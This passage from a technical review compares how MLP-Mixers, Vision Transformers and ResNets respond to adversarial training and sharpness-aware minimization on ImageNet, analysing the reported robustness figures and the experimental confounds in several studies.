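| Clean accuracy | 66.7 | 70.0 | 62.6 | 68.3 |
| WCAR, small budgets | 22.3 | 51.7 | 19.9 | 32.4 |
| WCAR, middle budgets | 0.06 | 22.3 | 0.10 | 13.5 |
| WCAR, large budgets | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 7.2 |
| Correct before and after every small attack, share of all images | 14.8 | 36.2 | 12.4 | 22.2 |
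| Score on corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C) | 30.0 | 42.3 | 26.6 | 38.4 |

Adversarial training improves the Mixer on every measure, but it helps the ViT more at small and middle budgets. At small budgets, the Mixer's WCAR rises by 12.6 points and the ViT's by 29.4, which widens the gap between them from 2.4 points to 19.3. At middle budgets, the Mixer gains 13.4 points and the ViT 22.3. The two are nearly equal only at large budgets, where both lose more than nine tenths of their correct answers.

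The ViT still gains more at small budgets when the share is taken over all images, 21.3 points compared with 9.7 for the Mixer. Each figure comes from a single training run, but variation between runs is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

#### Why clean accuracy went up

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but here it raised the ViT's by 3.3 points and the Mixer's by 5.7. The likely reason is that the light recipe lets both networks overfit, and attacked images act as extra augmentation. The Mixer would gain more because it is especially prone to overfitting. This explanation fits the results better than Tang and colleagues' broader conclusion that adversarial training can serve as a general technique for improving such networks.

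A second experiment supports this reading. The researchers trained ViT-B/16 with the stronger augmentation from the DeiT paper and added mixed batches with a budget of 0.5/255. Clean accuracy fell from 75.1% to 74.7%, so the gain disappeared once the network already had enough regularization. The smaller budget could also have contributed. They did not run this experiment on a Mixer.

They also tried to train this ViT on attacked images alone, but the training didn't converge. They suspect that combining strong augmentation with attacks makes the images too hard to learn.

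#### Why training at 16/255 gave so little protection at 0.5/255

The Mixer trained on perturbations of up to 16/255, yet it loses two thirds of its correct answers at 0.5/255, a budget 32 times smaller. This is puzzling, because a network trained on large perturbations should cope easily with small ones. The ViT trained at 0.5/255 with strong augmentation keeps 75.8% at small budgets, compared with 51.7% for the ViT trained at 16/255, but it keeps almost nothing at large budgets.

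Two causes seem possible, and neither has been tested directly. One is the mixture of clean and heavily attacked images. A network could learn to tell them apart and keep using fragile features on images that look clean, including those with a perturbation of 0.5/255.

The other possible cause is the set of attacks. WCAR includes three l2 attacks and one l1 attack. These attacks can concentrate a large change in a few pixels, and training against small changes everywhere doesn't prepare a network for that. The size of the l1 attack is also unclear, because Tang and colleagues give its three budgets as 0.5, 2 and 8 in the main text but as 100, 400 and 1,600 in the appendix. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 is only enough to change one value by half its range, while a budget of 100 is enough to change 100 values from 0 to 1.

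The Mixer might therefore trail the ViT because, after training, it is less robust to l-infinity perturbations or to one of the other attacks. The tables combine all nine attacks, so they don't show which.

#### How the CNNs responded

When Tang and colleagues trained models only on images attacked with PGD at 8/255, clean accuracy fell from 76.3% to 57.8% for ResNet-50 and from 66.6% to 60.1% for ViT-B/16. They describe the Mixer's drop as slight. Training on a mix of clean and attacked images also lowered the CNNs' clean accuracy. Adversarial training made the CNNs worse at recognizing corrupted photographs and handling different image decoders, while the ViT and the Mixer improved a little on both.

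From these results they conclude that ViTs and Mixers do better with adversarial training than CNNs. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because ResNet-50 started ten points above the ViT, under a light recipe that suits CNNs, and the two networks ended only 2.3 points apart. The tables of robustness after adversarial training include no CNNs. The study by Chen and colleagues is the best evidence that compares ResNets and Mixers in the same table, and its result is less favourable to Mixers.

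### Sharp minima

Chen and colleagues wanted to know why ViTs and Mixers need so much data or augmentation to match ResNets. They trained all three on ImageNet-1K with only random crops and flips, then measured how sensitive the loss was to small changes in the weights.

Near the end of training, the loss behaves roughly like the bottom of a bowl. If the weights move a distance r in the steepest direction, the loss rises by about

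$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{max}\, r^2$$

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A large λ_max means a sharp minimum. Researchers have often found that networks in flat minima do better on new images.

| Network | λ_max, ordinary training | λ_max, SAM | Clean accuracy, ordinary → SAM | Corrupted photographs, ordinary → SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 122.9 | not stated | 76.0 → 76.7 | 44.6 → 46.5 |
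| ResNet-152 | 179.8 | not stated | 78.5 → 79.3 | 50.0 → 52.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 738.8 | 20.9 | 74.6 → 79.9 | 46.6 → 56.5 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 1,644.4 | 22.5 | 66.4 → 77.4 | 33.8 → 48.8 |

Mixer-B/16 converges to the sharpest minimum, with a λ_max about nine times that of ResNet-152, which has nearly the same number of parameters. It also has a lower training error than ViT-B/16 but a much lower test accuracy, a sign of overfitting. Chen and colleagues think the reason may be that the softmax restricts self-attention, while nothing similar restricts the token-mixing MLP.

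The token-mixing MLPs themselves are not especially sharp, however. λ_max, computed separately for each kind of component, was 96 for the token-mixing MLPs, 418 for the channel-mixing MLPs and 1,042 for the patch embedding. The patch embedding was also the sharpest part of the ViT, at 300.

#### How SAM works

SAM replaces the ordinary training loss with the worst loss in a small neighbourhood of the weights:

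$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} L_{train}(\theta + v)$$

Here v is a change to the weights and ρ is the radius of the neighbourhood. Each update takes two passes. The optimizer first computes the gradient and moves a distance ρ uphill along it, to

$$\hat v = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L_{train}(\theta)}{\|\nabla L_{train}(\theta)\|_2}$$

It then computes the gradient at θ + v̂ and uses it to update the original weights θ. Adversarial training has the same structure, but it perturbs the image instead of the weights.

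The Mixer's accuracy peaked at a neighbourhood radius of ρ = 0.6, much larger than the best radius for ViT-B/16 (0.2) or the ResNets (0.02 to 0.05). At ρ = 0.05, Mixer-B/16 reached only 69.5% accuracy.

SAM has roughly the same effect as strong augmentation. Mixup and RandAugment, the augmentations in the Mixer's original recipe, raised Mixer-B/16's accuracy from 66.4% to 76.5% without SAM, and adding SAM raised it to 78.1%. Extra data also reduces the need for SAM, which improved the Mixer's accuracy by only 2.3 points with pretraining on ImageNet-21K, compared with 11.0 points without it.

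#### Do flat minima resist attacks on images?

A flat minimum protects against changes in the weights, and an adversarial attack changes the image. The two are connected in the first layer. The patch embedding multiplies each patch x by a matrix E, so an attacker who adds δ to the patch changes the result by Eδ. Exactly the same result would come from leaving the patch alone and changing the matrix by

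$$\Delta E = \frac{(E\delta)\,x^\top}{\|x\|_2^2}$$

because ΔE x = Eδ. A network that tolerates small changes to E should therefore also tolerate some changes to its input. The link is loose. An attacker chooses a separate δ for every patch of every image, whereas SAM looks for one change to the weights that raises the loss on a whole group of images, 32 at a time in these experiments.

For ordinarily trained networks, evidence on how SAM affects adversarial robustness is available only for ViTs. Chen and colleagues report PGD results only for adversarially trained networks, so their results don't show how SAM affects an ordinarily trained Mixer under attack. The closest evidence is from Shao and colleagues, who found that a ViT-B/16 trained with SAM scored 59.8% under AutoAttack at 0.255/255, compared with 39.8% for a standard one. The standard model was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, while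 the SAM model used no extra data, so the gap may not be due to SAM alone. Shao and colleagues nevertheless credit SAM, pointing to its resemblance to adversarial training.

Their certified results show the same pattern. At an l2 radius of 0.5, randomized smoothing certified correct answers on 50.4% of images for the ViT with SAM, 44.8% for DeiT-S and 39.7% for ViT-S/16. All of the SAM network's certified accuracies are multiples of 0.4%, which suggests it was tested on only 250 images. If so, the standard error is about three points, and its lead over DeiT-S could be due to chance.

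### Adversarial training with SAM

Chen and colleagues then combined the two methods, so that the training has to withstand the worst change to the weights and the worst change to the image at once:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta + v,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

One backward pass provides the gradients for both v and δ, and a second provides the weight update. One-step adversarial training already needs two passes, so SAM adds very little computation. The perturbation budget in training was 2/255, half the usual test budget for ImageNet.

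The table gives accuracy in percent without and with SAM. The paper reports accuracy with SAM and the change SAM made, and subtracting that change gives accuracy without SAM. The last column is PGD accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which is approximately the share of correct answers that remain correct under the attack.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps, 2/255 | Share surviving |
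|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 70.8 → 70.1 | 53.2 → 54.1 | 75 → 77 |
| ResNet-101 | 44 million | 74.0 → 73.6 | 57.4 → 58.8 | 78 → 80 |
| ResNet-152 | 60 million | 75.5 → 75.1 | 59.2 → 61.0 | 78 → 81 |
| ViT-S/16 | 22 million | 72.0 → 73.2 | 52.8 → 58.0 | 73 → 79 |
| ViT-B/32 | 88 million | 66.9 → 69.9 | 47.6 → 54.0 | 71 → 77 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 72.8 → 76.7 | 54.3 → 62.0 | 75 → 81 |
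| Mixer-S/16 | 18 million | 64.9 → 67.1 | 46.0 → 50.1 | 71 → 75 |
| Mixer-B/32 | 60 million | 60.2 → 69.3 | 40.6 → 54.5 | 67 → 79 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 59 million | 62.8 → 73.9 | 42.5 → 59.8 | 68 → 81 |

After adversarial training without SAM, the three Mixers are the least robust networks in the table. Mixer-B/16 keeps 42.5% accuracy under attack, 16.7 points less than ResNet-152 and 11.8 less than ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 is 10.7 points ahead of it with fewer than half as many parameters. After ordinary training, Mixers resist attacks better than ResNets, so adversarial training without SAM reverses their order.

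With SAM, Mixer-B/16's accuracy under attack rises to 59.8%, which is higher than that of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, 1.2 points below ResNet-152 and 2.2 points below ViT-B/16. Like those two models, it keeps 81% of its correct answers under attack, so the remaining gap comes from its lower clean accuracy.

Higher clean accuracy explains only part of the Mixer's improvement. If 68% of its correct answers had continued to survive the attack, the rise in clean accuracy to 73.9% would have brought its accuracy under attack to about 50%. The other ten points come from a larger share of its correct answers surviving.

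#### Signs of overfitting

Without SAM, the smaller Mixer-S/16 does better than Mixer-B/16 both on clean images and under attack, probably because the larger network overfits. With SAM, Mixer-B/16 leads by almost ten points under attack. The larger ViT-B/16 is slightly ahead of ViT-S/16 even without SAM.

The plain recipe put the Mixers at a disadvantage. Their designers trained them with strong augmentation, which Chen and colleagues removed so that all three families saw the same kind of images. The results without SAM therefore come from Mixers with much less regularization than usual, and they don't show that all-MLP networks are bad at learning from attacked images. None of these studies tried the designers' augmentations in adversarial training.

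#### Patch size

Among adversarially trained networks, those with smaller patches are more robust. Mixer-B/16 is 5.3 points more robust than Mixer-B/32 with SAM, and ViT-B/16 is 8.0 points more robust than ViT-B/32. The attacks on ordinarily trained networks had suggested that larger patches might help, because the most robust networks had patches of 16 pixels or more. But those attacks didn't include a pair of Mixers that differed mainly in patch size.

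Part of that lead comes from the higher clean accuracy of models with smaller patches. But the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack is also higher, by two to four points. Larger patches could still help an ordinarily trained network at very small perturbation budgets, where the attacker exploits different weaknesses, but they don't protect against attacks in general.

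#### How strong was the test?

The attack took ten steps of 0.25/255, so it could move a colour value by at most 2.5/255, just enough to get from the original value to the edge of the budget. A stronger attack would lower all of these scores, probably by different amounts for different networks. When Bai and colleagues replaced a ten-step attack with AutoAttack, robust accuracy fell by 5.5 to 7.8 points, depending on the network. That 2.3-point spread is larger than the 1.2-point gap between Mixer-B/16 and ResNet-152.

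The training also differed across families. The ResNets trained for 90 epochs with SGD, and the ViTs and Mixers for 300 with AdamW. Chen and colleagues say that longer training had almost no effect on the ResNets, but they also searched for the best ρ for each kind of network. In adversarial training, they used 0.25 for Mixer-B/16 and 0.05 for the ResNets.

### What a controlled comparison found for ViTs

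Bai and colleagues adversarially trained their DeiT-S and ResNet-50, which have similar size and clean accuracy, for 100 epochs, using one-step attacks with a budget of 4/255. The outcome depended strongly on details of the training recipe, several of which would also affect a Mixer.

#### Collapse under strong augmentation

At first, DeiT-S classified only about 4% of images correctly under a five-step PGD attack after adversarial training. Bai and colleagues attribute this to combining attacked images with three strong augmentations (RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix), which made the training images too hard to learn. When they gradually increased augmentation strength over the first ten epochs, accuracy under the same attack rose to about 44%.

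Removing the strong augmentation and training DeiT-S like a ResNet, with SGD, also prevented the collapse. But its clean accuracy was 6.6 points lower than with the warm-up, and its accuracy under a 100-step attack was 8.4 points lower, at 31.9%. By contrast, the ResNet's adversarial training collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with strong augmentation.

Like DeiT-S, a Mixer trained on ImageNet-1K needs strong regularization. Adding attacks to the Mixer's original recipe may therefore cause the same collapse, and the warm-up is an obvious thing to try. SAM may also help, since it regularizes the network without making the training images harder.

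#### ReLU and GELU

When each network was trained with its own recipe, DeiT-S was clearly more robust than ResNet-50. Most ResNets use the ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. ViTs and Mixers use GELU, whose slope changes smoothly. Bai and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU in ResNet-50 and kept the rest of its recipe the same. The table gives accuracy in percent at 4/255.

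| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ReLU | 66.77 | 34.19 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50, GELU | 67.38 | 40.98 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S, GELU | 66.50 | 41.03 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

Switching from ReLU to a smoother activation function raised ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack by 9.1 points, to within 0.01 points of DeiT-S, or five of the 50,000 validation images. Smoothness probably matters because adversarial training relies on gradients with respect to the image. With ReLU, a small change to the image can turn units on or off and change the gradient abruptly, which makes both the attack and the weight update less reliable.

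Attention therefore gave DeiT-S no measurable advantage over a CNN with the same activation. The two designs may still differ in robustness at other sizes or with other training recipes, but a nine-point gap can come from the activation function alone.

#### What this means for Mixers

Chen and colleagues compared Mixers, which use the smooth activation GELU, with ResNets. They followed the original settings for the ResNets, which means ReLU, a non-smooth activation. If GELU improved ResNet-152 by even a third of the 6.8 points that it added for ResNet-50 under ten-step PGD, the CNN's lead over Mixer-B/16 would grow from 1.2 points to about 3.5.

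The gain could also be smaller than that, because the budget was 2/255 instead of 4/255 and SAM may already provide some of the benefit of a smoother activation. But SAM did little for the ResNets, which suggests that it doesn't solve whatever problem ReLU causes. A well-tuned CNN would probably beat the best of these Mixers by a few points at equal size.

Tang and colleagues claim that Mixers and ViTs respond better to adversarial training than CNNs, but some of the difference may come from GELU, since their CNNs included standard ResNets, which don't use it. The activation can't explain why their Mixer gained so much less than their ViT, because both use GELU. Both studies with Mixers found that the Mixer trails the ViT, by 19.3 points in WCAR at small budgets in one study and by 11.8 points under PGD without SAM in the other.

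### Later all-MLP networks

The adversarially trained Mixers in these studies date from 2021. Cheng and colleagues studied MLP networks again in 2023. They added convolutions to single components and varied how the network divided the image from layer to layer. Their most robust design splits the image into separate pieces and merges them in stages. Shrinking the feature maps as a Swin Transformer does did not improve robustness.

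They conclude that adding convolution to any component makes a network more robust. Shao and colleagues found the opposite for an ordinarily trained ViT-B/16. Under AutoAttack at 0.255/255, the standard version had 39.8% accuracy, while a version with ResNet layers in front had 27.7%. Cheng and colleagues' final MLP version had better clean and robust accuracy than a standard Mixer, but it replaces some of the Mixer's linear layers with convolutions. It is therefore a hybrid, and its success is not evidence for a purely MLP design.

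These results don't show where a Mixer would rank among the robust image classifiers of 2026. The 2021 studies tested their Mixers at 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255, so there is no score at 4/255 to compare with those of other ImageNet models. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for adversarial defences, covered only the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when Tang and colleagues described it, so it could not include a Mixer trained on ImageNet.
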